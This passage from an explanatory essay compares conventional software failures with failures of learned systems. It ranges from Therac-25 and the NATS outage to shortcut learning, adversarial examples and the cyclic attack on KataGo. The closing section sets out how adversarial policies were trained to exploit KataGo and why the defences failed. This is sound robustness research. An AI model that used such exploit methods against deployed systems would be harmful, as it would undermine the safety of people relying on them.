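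The same fault may have caused an earlier accident, after which AECL thought it had fixed the machine. In July 1985, a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped five times during one treatment and showed "no dose" each time, and the operator kept pressing the key to proceed. The patient received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL could not reproduce the problem but suspected a faulty switch that sensed the turntable's position. It improved the switches and the related software, and told hospitals that the machine was now at least five orders of magnitude safer. When a woman at Yakima developed striped burns that December, the staff did not believe the machine could have caused them, partly because of this claim. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration later thought that the counter had probably caused the Hamilton accident. If he was right, AECL had fixed a different problem,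 and the repair mainly made people more confident in the machine.

In 1987 AECL recalled the Therac-25 machines for extensive changes, including hardware safeguards against software errors. Leveson and Turner argue that building a machine that relied on software alone to prevent an overdose was a more basic mistake than the two programming errors. They warn against treating those errors as the whole problem, because almost any complex program will do something unexpected under some conditions.

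### One valid flight plan

The Therac-25's software was poorly documented and barely tested on its own. Britain's system for processing flight plans had a much better development history, but it failed on 28 August 2023 because of a single flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel wrote for the CAA, the UK's aviation regulator, explains how.

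An airline's flight plan lists waypoints, which are named positions along the route. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, adds further waypoints and passes the plan to each country on the route. The British system then has to find the part of the route in UK airspace. For the Paris flight, it found the entry point correctly and then looked for the exit. It rejected the first two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them and they were not in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was Deauville in France, with the code DVL. The system accepted it because the original plan contained a DVL, but that DVL was Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

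The system now calculated that the flight left British airspace long before entering it. The program treated this as a sign of corrupt data, and the system disconnected itself to avoid sending false information to air traffic controllers. The backup system took over, received the same plan, ran the same software and disconnected too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

Staff could still enter flight plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, while the system handled about 800 in a busy hour. Controllers limited the number of flights for safety, and the panel found no safety incidents caused directly by the failure. The disruption affected over 700,000 people, often for several days, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

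The flight plan complied with international rules, and experts knew that waypoints could share a code. NATS, the company that runs the UK's air traffic control, had told the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, that the system must handle duplicates. The programming was more complicated than expected, and the code never included the necessary logic. The Ariane 5 specification did not mention the dangerous condition, but this one did, so a reader would have concluded that the system could handle it.

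Both companies argued that nobody could reasonably have found the fault before the system went into service. The system had processed more than 15 million plans without this case arising. The route had to include two waypoints with the same code, one before UK airspace and one just after it. The airline's own plan had to include the first but omit both the second and the true exit point. That rarity explains why the fault stayed hidden in use, but it is a weaker excuse for missing it in testing. The requirement was in writing, so a tester could have written a case for it, and the panel said it would have expected both companies to check that the code met the requirement.

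The engineers saw an alarm and a system that would not restart. A separate computer passed plans from Eurocontrol to the British system and kept each one in a queue until it received confirmation that the plan had been processed. The Paris plan was never fully processed, so the computer sent it again at every reconnection, and the system disconnected again. The failure was perfectly repeatable, and the engineers reproduced it each time they tried to recover, but they did not know that one plan was causing it. The on-call specialist took an hour and a half to reach the site, and a more senior engineer could not interpret the message in the fault log.

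More than four hours passed before anyone asked Frequentis Comsoft for help. Its engineers estimated that they then found a solution within 30 minutes. The solution was to move the plan into a separate queue until someone released it. NATS also added filters to stop similar plans from reaching the system. The company defended shutting down on an error as the safest option, since the software could not detect whether one plan or many were bad. The CAA's panel still thought the designers should have provided a way to set aside a plan that the system could not process.

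### Corrupted data in a flight computer

On 28 November 2025, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data essential to the flight controls of its A320 family of jets. The problem arose without an unusual command or flight plan. Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft were affected, more than half the world's A320-family fleet.

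The finding came from an analysis of an incident. According to Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025), this was probably a JetBlue flight from Cancun to Newark on 30 October. The aircraft began to descend without a command, so its own movement was the crew's first sign of trouble. The autopilot corrected the descent after several seconds. AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive* reports that regulators were concerned that a more severe movement of the elevators, the surfaces that pitch the nose up or down, could exceed the aircraft's structural limits.

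Radiation can change a stored bit in any computer, and engineers can't predict which bit or when, so repeating the flight would not necessarily repeat the failure. But the aircraft's vulnerability depended on its software. AeroMorning reports that the problem affected one type of flight-control computer with software version L104, but not with earlier versions. Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, passed on a press report that linked the problem to an update intended to prevent loss of control in flight, though he warned that the report might be misleading in places. If the link is correct, a change made for safety introduced the weakness. AECL also introduced a weakness when it removed interlocks, though for a different reason.

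Airlines had to act before the next routine flight. Briefly's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after recent mid-air incident* quoted industry sources who expected most of the work to be reverting to the previous software version, with new hardware for hundreds of jets. After an incident on one aircraft, Airbus could identify thousands of others at risk because anyone could look up which computer and software version each carried.

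## What do conventional software failures have in common?

The Patriot, the Therac-25 and Britain's flight-planning system did very different jobs, but their software failed in much the same way. In each case, someone had left a defect in the program long before it caused harm. The program worked until an input, a keystroke or a running time triggered the defect, and engineers who found the defect could remove it by changing the code.

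### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, names each stage of this sequence. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause, or supposed cause, of an error. In the Therac-25 overdose at Yakima, the fault was the instruction that added one to the one-byte counter, the error was the resulting zero in the counter, and the failure was the unfiltered beam.

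The counter presumably returned to zero many times without hurting anyone, because each time the program skipped only a safety check, and the turntable was usually in the right position. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant while it produces no error, and they note that many errors never affect what the user receives, for example because the program overwrites a wrong value before using it. A system can therefore contain many faults and still work correctly for years.

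When one component fails, its failure becomes a fault for whatever depends on it. In Ariane 5, the failed inertial unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which processed it correctly as if it were flight data.

Under these definitions, a system fails when it does not perform its function, meaning what people intend it to do. The written specification only describes that function, so a program can comply with every line of it and still fail because the specification is faulty.

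### Why the same input fails every time

Software does not wear out at unpredictable times the way pumps do, as Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Its faults are present from the start, and chance affects when it fails only because its surroundings supply inputs in an unpredictable order. The set of inputs that cause failure stays the same until somebody changes the code.

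Because a conventional program fails on a fixed set of inputs, an engineer can repeat a failure, trace it to particular instructions and correct them, usually in one place. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe a program that had to compare three points on a radar screen. It failed on 1,297 of a million test cases. In one call, the programmer had typed y[i] instead of y[j], so the correction was to change one letter.

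For this to work, "input" has to include everything that affects the result, such as the contents of the computer's memory. Another program in the same experiment contained a function that didn't set its return value on one path. On that path, it returned whatever an earlier calculation had left in that part of memory, which was acceptable on some calls and wrong on others. The program's instructions never changed, but an engineer who reran it with the same radar data, without restoring the memory, might not have reproduced the failure.

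Timing can make a fixed fault look random too. Suppose the water tank's controller stores the level as two numbers, metres and centimetres, and updates the metres first. As the water rises from 3.99 to 4.00 metres, the memory briefly holds 4 metres and 99 centimetres. A separate task reads the level once a second for the operator's display. If it reads between the two updates, the display jumps by a metre and then returns to normal.

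If the gap lasts one microsecond, this happens about once in every million times the water crosses a metre mark. A tank whose water crosses a mark ten times a day would show a false reading about once in 270 years. The owner of a thousand such tanks would see one about every hundred days, nearly always on a different tank, and might well blame electrical noise. If a busy computer interrupts the update for a hundredth of a second between the two numbers, the chance that time rises to one in a hundred. The cause is always the unprotected gap between two instructions, and a tester who forces the display task to read during the gap will get the false reading every time.

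Avižienis and colleagues call a fault solid if engineers can reproduce it systematically and elusive if they can't. They say most faults that remain in large, complex software after testing are elusive, because they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. This weakens the traditional claim that software failures are repeatable.

Testing also leaves behind the faults that rarely cause a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that engineers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. They cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running time. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly one far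 worse than the old. The only way they see to rule this out is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

### Why a backup helps less than expected

Engineers protect machines against wear by adding spares, since two pumps rarely fail at the same moment. But two copies of a program have the same faults, so an input that makes the main copy fail will usually make the backup fail too, as happened in both Ariane 5 and the British flight-planning system. Copies do help with elusive faults, because a second attempt rarely recreates the exact timing of the first. According to Avižienis and colleagues, protection against solid faults requires separate designs.

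One way to get separate designs is N-version programming. Several teams write their own programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a voting routine accepts the majority answer. Butler and Finelli show why this looks so attractive. Suppose three programs each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, so that a failure of one says nothing about whether another will fail on the same input. The probability that at least two fail together is then about

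3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹².

If the three programs fail independently and run once a second, the system fails about once in a hundred million hours. Without independence, its chance of failing in a given hour could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence with 27 programs. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which they had checked much more thoroughly.

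Individually, the programs did well. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than one case in a thousand. If the programs had failed independently, at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 130 cases. They did so in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but the cosines of two very small angles are so close to 1 that a computer with limited precision may treat them as equal. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero at one of the points but forgot 180 degrees, which occurs when that point lies between the other two. This omission caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever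 the second did. About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs, and the researchers did not think any of these shared faults came from an unclear specification.

Programs may fail together even if their programmers never make the same mistake. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on 10% of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. But both fail on 1% of the hard inputs, which is one input in 10,000 overall, or a hundred times as often. One program's failure is evidence that the input is hard and that the other programs are at risk.

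The experiment used students and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other applications. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of inaccuracies. But Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the main conclusion. A later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, *Modelling software design diversity*, finds clear evidence that separate versions make a system more reliable than a single version does. Multiplying the versions' failure rates together is the wrong way to calculate that gain.

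Separate versions of a program can also help detect errors. On the Airbus A310, two different programs control the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by more than a set amount. Two outputs can't produce a majority, but a mismatch alerts the crew that something is wrong, and the aircraft can land safely without the system. If both programs make the same mistake, the crew gets no warning.

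Cost long restricted N-version programming mainly to safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again, now that large language models have made each version of a program much cheaper to write.

### How much can testing prove?

Suppose a program has passed n tests without a failure. If p is the probability that it fails on a random input, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that would make this chance only 5%:

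(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a program passes n tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 3/n of inputs, provided that the tests resemble the inputs it will meet in use. For a thousand tests, that limit is about 0.3%. The same formula works for time if failures occur at a constant rate, with n as the number of hours without a failure.

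The most often quoted reliability target for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would require running the system for three billion hours without a failure, which would take one machine about 340,000 years, or a thousand machines 340 years. Littlewood and Strigini note that if a system just met this target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft using it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

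Butler and Finelli start from a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in ten billion hours, so a tester with one copy could expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini instead ask what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a failure-free test. They find an even chance that the program will run for at least as long again before it fails, so an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure requires a billion-hour test. These calculations give different figures because they answer slightly different questions, but all the figures are far beyond any practical test.

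An observer can start with more confidence in a program if there are other grounds for it, such as a simple design, small changes to a trusted older product, a good record with the same development method, or mathematical proof that the code matches its specification. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that each of these adds some confidence, but that no combination available in 1993 could justify a claim that complex software would fail only once in a billion hours. Proof is also limited because the specification itself may be wrong.

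The 3/n bound does not depend on how a system was built, so it applies to the street-camera classifier as much as to an autopilot. But the autopilot's engineers can also use evidence from its specification and code, and confidence in the most reliable systems depends heavily on such evidence. The classifier has no complete specification to reason from.

### Is machine learning an exception?

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that people exaggerate the difference between AI and older technology. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of a model's performance.) They draw on studies of disasters such as Chernobyl, the space shuttle Challenger and the Therac-25. They argue that people often knew about the hazards beforehand, but their organisations were in a hurry, discouraged bad news or trusted parts that had each passed their own tests. They find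 the same habits among companies that develop AI.

Kroll and colleagues argue that conventional systems can also behave in baffling ways, because any complex system can surprise people who don't fully understand it. On one shuttle mission they mention, a crack in a sensor circuit turned a diode into a capacitor, and each control module then interpreted the sensors differently. They also argue that many developers have come to neglect requirements engineering, the work of establishing what a system must do, because they treat machine learning as an entirely new kind of software.

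One of their examples is a healthcare model in the United States that selected patients for extra care. Its developers used past healthcare costs to measure how ill each patient was. Black patients spend much less on healthcare than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would cause it. As with Ariane 5, the failure came from a particular assumption that a reviewer who knew the facts could have found in the design.

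Records of outages also suggest that learned systems often fail for ordinary reasons. Papasian and Underwood, in *How ML Breaks* (2020), reviewed the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. A pipeline is the chain of programs that collects data, trains a model and puts it into service. Most of the outages were not specific to machine learning and had more to do with distributing the work over many computers. McGlohon (2021), in a conference talk, lists the usual causes as incorrectly validated releases, overloaded servers and unexpected interactions between systems. An engineer can investigate such an outage in the same way as the British flight-planning failure.

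But outage counts include only failures that somebody has noticed. When the street-camera classifier produces a wrong label, the programs around it still deliver that label on time. According to an O'Reilly handbook, the most common failures in training a model, such as missing data, software bugs and broken hardware, also affect ordinary data pipelines, but a model can also fail silently because of its data, for instance when some kinds of case are too rare in it. *ML Outage Fable* (Underwood, 2021) says that model quality is so hard to monitor that many incidents are first discovered in public. Outage counts are therefore good evidence of what stops a service from running, but they can easily miss wrong outputs from a service that is running normally.

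Neither argument explains the classifier's mistake about the man in the grey coat. The mistake is a failure by the definition of Avižienis and colleagues, because the system's function is to detect pedestrians. But an investigator may find that the training code is correct, every photograph has the right label and the classifier passed its test with 98% accuracy. Nothing corresponds to the mistyped letter in the radar program. The wrong output comes from the combined effect of a vast number of parameters, whose values were set by the training procedure and not chosen by any person. A better-run organisation might discover the mistake sooner, but that would not explain why the same parameters give the right label when the man wears a brown coat.

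## Why do learned systems fail on inputs that look ordinary?

A classifier is trained only to match the labels that people supplied, so it can use any features of a photograph that help it do so. If most pedestrians in the training photographs stand out from their background, a classifier that responds to contrast may score almost as well as one that responds to people. That would explain why the street-camera classifier detects a man in a brown coat against a grey wall but misses him when his coat is grey.

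### Cues that happen to match the label

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When they moved the shapes elsewhere, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned the positions rather than the shapes.

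At least three rules fitted the training pictures: one based on shape, one on position, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The held-back test pictures followed the same arrangement, so nobody could tell from a good score on them which rule the network had learned. The shortcut also depended on the network's design, because a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have taken it.

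Similarly, cows in real photographs usually stand on grass, and some classifiers fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a model that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. This helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

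In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) measured how much a cue of this kind can distort a result. They examined a model for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The model detected several conditions, including pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain.

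The researchers scored the two groups separately. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. Four-fifths of the pneumothorax cases in the test had a drain, which raised the overall score. A patient with a drain already has a diagnosis and is usually out of danger, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill, so the model did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. The comparison doesn't prove that the model was responding to the drain, because untreated cases may also be harder to see. Erasing the drains from the same images would be a stronger test.

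Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove a shortcut. If four-fifths of the pneumothorax cases in a collection of X-rays show a chest drain, the drain is as useful a cue in ten million X-rays as in ten thousand. Geirhos and colleagues noted in 2020 that even very large datasets contained many such cues.

### Equal scores, different models

When a shortcut gives the best possible test score, every model that trains successfully on the data should adopt it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected a doctor's judgement, which may have drawn on information missing from the photograph, so a model that ignored the ink would have scored lower.

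Often, however, many different rules score equally well, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the model learns. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models with similar test scores.

The water tank shows how this can happen. Suppose it has two level sensors, with readings s₁ and s₂, and a learned model estimates the level as

a × s₁ + b × s₂.

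The sensors always agree in the training data, so any weights with a + b = 1 give a perfect estimate. A common training method, gradient descent, starts from random weights and repeatedly moves each one a little in the direction that reduces the error. Because the two readings are equal, each step changes a and b by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. Starting weights of 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.6 and 0.4, while starting weights of −0.2 and 0.6 become 0.1 and 0.9.

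The two models differ only in the random numbers they started from, and both pass every test. Then the second sensor fails and reads zero while the tank holds four metres of water. The first model estimates 2.4 metres, so the controller leaves the inlet valve shut. The second model estimates 0.4 metres, so the controller opens the valve and floods the floor.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in full-sized models. They trained each model several times, changing only details that should not matter, such as the random seed used to generate the starting weights. They confirmed that the copies did about equally well on the usual test, then applied stress tests. Some of these tests compared results between subgroups, some used images with added noise or from a different instrument, and some altered one example at a time to see whether the answer changed when it should not.

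The copies behaved differently in every field the researchers tried: computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. This variation is the main evidence for underspecification. If the stress tests had simply been harder than the usual test, all the copies should have lost about the same accuracy.

An overseer who has watched one copy for a year may therefore know little about how its retrained replacement will behave in unusual conditions, even if the data and the test score are the same. Conventional software seldom has this problem, since recompiling the tank's code gives a program with the same four rules. The result is also encouraging, because a model with the intended rule may be among those that score equally well, so developers who test for that rule directly may not have to give up accuracy to get it.

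### Groups that nobody recorded

A good average can also conceal a group on which the system does badly. Suppose one street photograph in a hundred shows a wheelchair user, and the classifier gets half of these wrong but only 1.5% of the others. Its error rate is

0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 1.5% ≈ 2%,

the same as in the original test. Of the roughly 200 errors in 10,000 test photographs, 50 would involve the hundred photographs of wheelchair users. But the people who labelled the photographs recorded only whether each contained a pedestrian, so nobody could discover this from the table of results.

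Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification. One of their examples is a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.994. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures in the test by position and appearance. The model had found 98.1% of all the fractures, but only 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% of those that were subtle. Only 38 fractures were subtle, so the last figure is based on about four misses. But subtle fractures made up 6% of the total and about a third of the misses, and doctors are most likely to need help with them.

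The same researchers compared three ways to find such groups. Experts can list the groups in advance and label the test cases by group, but they will leave out any group they don't think of. An auditor can look for patterns among the errors, as the radiologist did with chest drains, but a rare group may have too few errors to show a pattern. A computer can also sort the images into clusters by the model's internal representation of them, and report the clusters with the most errors. This worked well for pneumothorax, where 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error one. On a collection of limb X-rays, the clusters barely separated the groups that mattered.

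Medical researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that failures do not always follow recorded categories such as a patient's age or sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that some failures depend on properties of the image signal that hospitals do not log. Clustering may miss these too, because training encourages a network to ignore differences irrelevant to the label. An image misclassified because of such a difference may end up in the same cluster as images that the network classifies correctly.

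### How close is the nearest error?

The image with one altered pixel that Cummings mentions is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed so that a model gets it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Geometry explains much of why a classifier with a low error rate can still get inputs wrong that are very close to ones it gets right.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Suppose the classifier labels this photograph correctly. We add noise to each number independently, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies. We assume that the noise never changes the correct label and that the boundary between correctly and incorrectly labelled images is flat.

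Let d be the distance from the photograph to the boundary. A noisy copy crosses the boundary only if the part of the noise that points straight at it is greater than d. This part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the space has. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

1 − Φ(d/σ) = 0.01, so d ≈ 2.33σ.

The noise as a whole is much longer. Its squared length is the sum of 150,528 squares that average σ² each, so its typical length is

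σ × √150,528 ≈ 388σ.

The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy, even though 99% of the noisy copies get the right label. Random noise spreads over 150,528 directions, and very little of it points toward the boundary, so someone who knows the right direction needs only a tiny change. If the numbers run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.1, the nearest error is 0.233 away. Spread evenly, that changes each number by 0.0006, about a sixth of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital photograph. In three dimensions, typical noise has a length of only 1.7σ, so the nearest error would be further away than most noisy copies.

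This calculation comes from *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), which also tests it on real networks, whose boundaries are not flat. For each test image, the researchers found the noise level that produced 1% errors and then searched for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. When they added noise of σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is 0.246 away, and the researchers found one at 0.189.

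Ford and colleagues also used a theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, that needs no assumption about the boundary's shape. If a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of an error. No boundary shape gives a larger median distance than a flat one. However, the theorem applies to the noisy copies, not to the original photograph. It also covers only artificial noise, not the variation between real street scenes, which has no exact mathematical description. Gilmer and others proved similar limits in 2018, but Ford and colleagues note that such proofs typically covered only simple artificial data.

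A system can thus have a small average error and still have errors very close to most inputs. Moving those errors farther away is also hard. If the boundary between correct and incorrect outputs is flat, doubling the distance to the nearest error would require the error rate on noisy inputs to fall from one in a hundred to about one in 600,000.

It is less clear how much adversarial examples matter for a street camera with no attacker, because ordinary variation rarely takes the one direction an attacker would choose. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied an artificial image task with practically unlimited training data. The network's ordinary test errors were mostly on images close to the true dividing line between the classes, which people also found harder. Adversarial errors existed almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the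 researchers searched only among images the task itself could have produced, the number of adversarial errors fell by 90%. This suggests that most adversarial examples are images a camera would seldom take. But the task was tightly controlled, and a real training set leaves much larger gaps.

### Accidents of one model or patterns in the data?

The geometry predicts how far away the nearest error is, but it doesn't explain why the boundary lies where it does. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that its position reflects real patterns in the data. Photographs contain faint patterns that help to predict the label but change easily and mean nothing to people. A network learns these patterns because they improve its accuracy, and an attacker can alter them without a person noticing any change.

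*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes two findings that support this view. In one experiment, researchers trained networks only on adversarial images. For example, they might slightly change a photograph of a dog so that an existing network labelled it a cat, then label it "cat" themselves. The training set would look mislabelled to a person, yet networks trained on it did well on ordinary photographs. If each change had exploited an accident in the first network, a second network should have learned nothing about cats from it. In the other experiment, the researchers removed the fragile patterns from the training images, which made networks less vulnerable but also less accurate.

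This explains why an adversarial example made for one network often works against another. It also suggests that a second network would be a poor backup for the first, because the two may make the same errors, as Knight and Leveson's programs did.

Ilyas and colleagues' account does not cover every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use fragile patterns from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular set of weights. The fragile patterns may also be less alien to people than Ilyas and colleagues supposed. People asked to choose the label that a computer would give to an adversarial image did well above chance on most of the images tested. Ilyas and colleagues' explanation is largely compatible with Ford and colleagues', since a boundary that follows fragile patterns can still lie at the distance that Ford and colleagues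 calculate.

### A Go champion with a blind spot

Most experiments with adversarial images assume an attacker who can edit the pixels, but an attacker in the board game Go can only make legal moves. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program published in 2019, learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. KataGo plays better when it searches more positions for each move.

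In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal weights. The first attack made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. When the researchers added a rule that prevented the early pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 new games.

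They repeated the training against this protected version and got a different attack, which they call cyclic. The attacking program builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds it with a ring, and the attacker surrounds the ring. KataGo has "numerous opportunities to save its group", according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, but does not take them. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

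The cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate it plays much better than any human. The attack still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the attacker used about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

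The attacking program is not good at Go. Tony Wang, a novice player on the research team, beat it by 65.5 points in one of the team's published *Human games* and by 36.5 in another. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the program's games and learned to carry out the attack himself. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reported that he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. On a public server, he also won after giving a KataGo bot nine free stones, a head start big enough for a professional to beat practically any opponent. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against several other leading programs.

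KataGo is very strong in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but he had a two-stone head start and said he could not be sure of winning consistently, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Pelrine faced an older version, so the comparison is loose, but nothing in KataGo's ordinary games would have suggested that an amateur could beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them.

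KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions a move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new network, it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested stronger defences (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more cyclic positions. They also put an earlier version through nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat it and it learned to resist. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutions caused the weakness. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues and one figure from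 *Adversarial policies in Go*. In each row, the researchers had trained the cyclic attacker against the defence listed.

| Network and defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo May 2023, some cyclic positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo May 2023, same defence | 100,000 | 17.5% |
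| KataGo December 2023, more cyclic positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023, same defence | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo May 2024, positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made new attacks take more computation to develop. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round version when that version searched 512 positions a move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. It was also easy to make KataGo safe against any attacker that did not change. However, none of the defended programs could reliably beat an attacker trained specifically against it.

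Defences in other fields have followed a similar course. *Position* (2025) describes a cycle in which researchers build a defence against one kind of attack and others then find a way round it. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example from quantum computing, where a learned program called a decoder works out which errors have occurred. After retraining, successful attacks at the decoder's weakest point fell from 36,610 to 1,339. A new attacker then found another weak point, which accounted for most of its successful attacks.

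In a comment on *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, Wu attributes the persistence of the cyclic attack to KataGo's training data. Rings of stones can differ in size, the space they enclose, whether the group inside is alive, and many other ways, which makes for a huge number of combinations. Such rings rarely occur when KataGo plays against itself, and what it learns from ordinary fights between groups does not seem to carry over to them. Each attacker finds one or two of the many flaws, and retraining on those leaves the others in place. People find the variants about equally easy to handle, and Tseng and colleagues note that a novice can quickly learn to defend against them.

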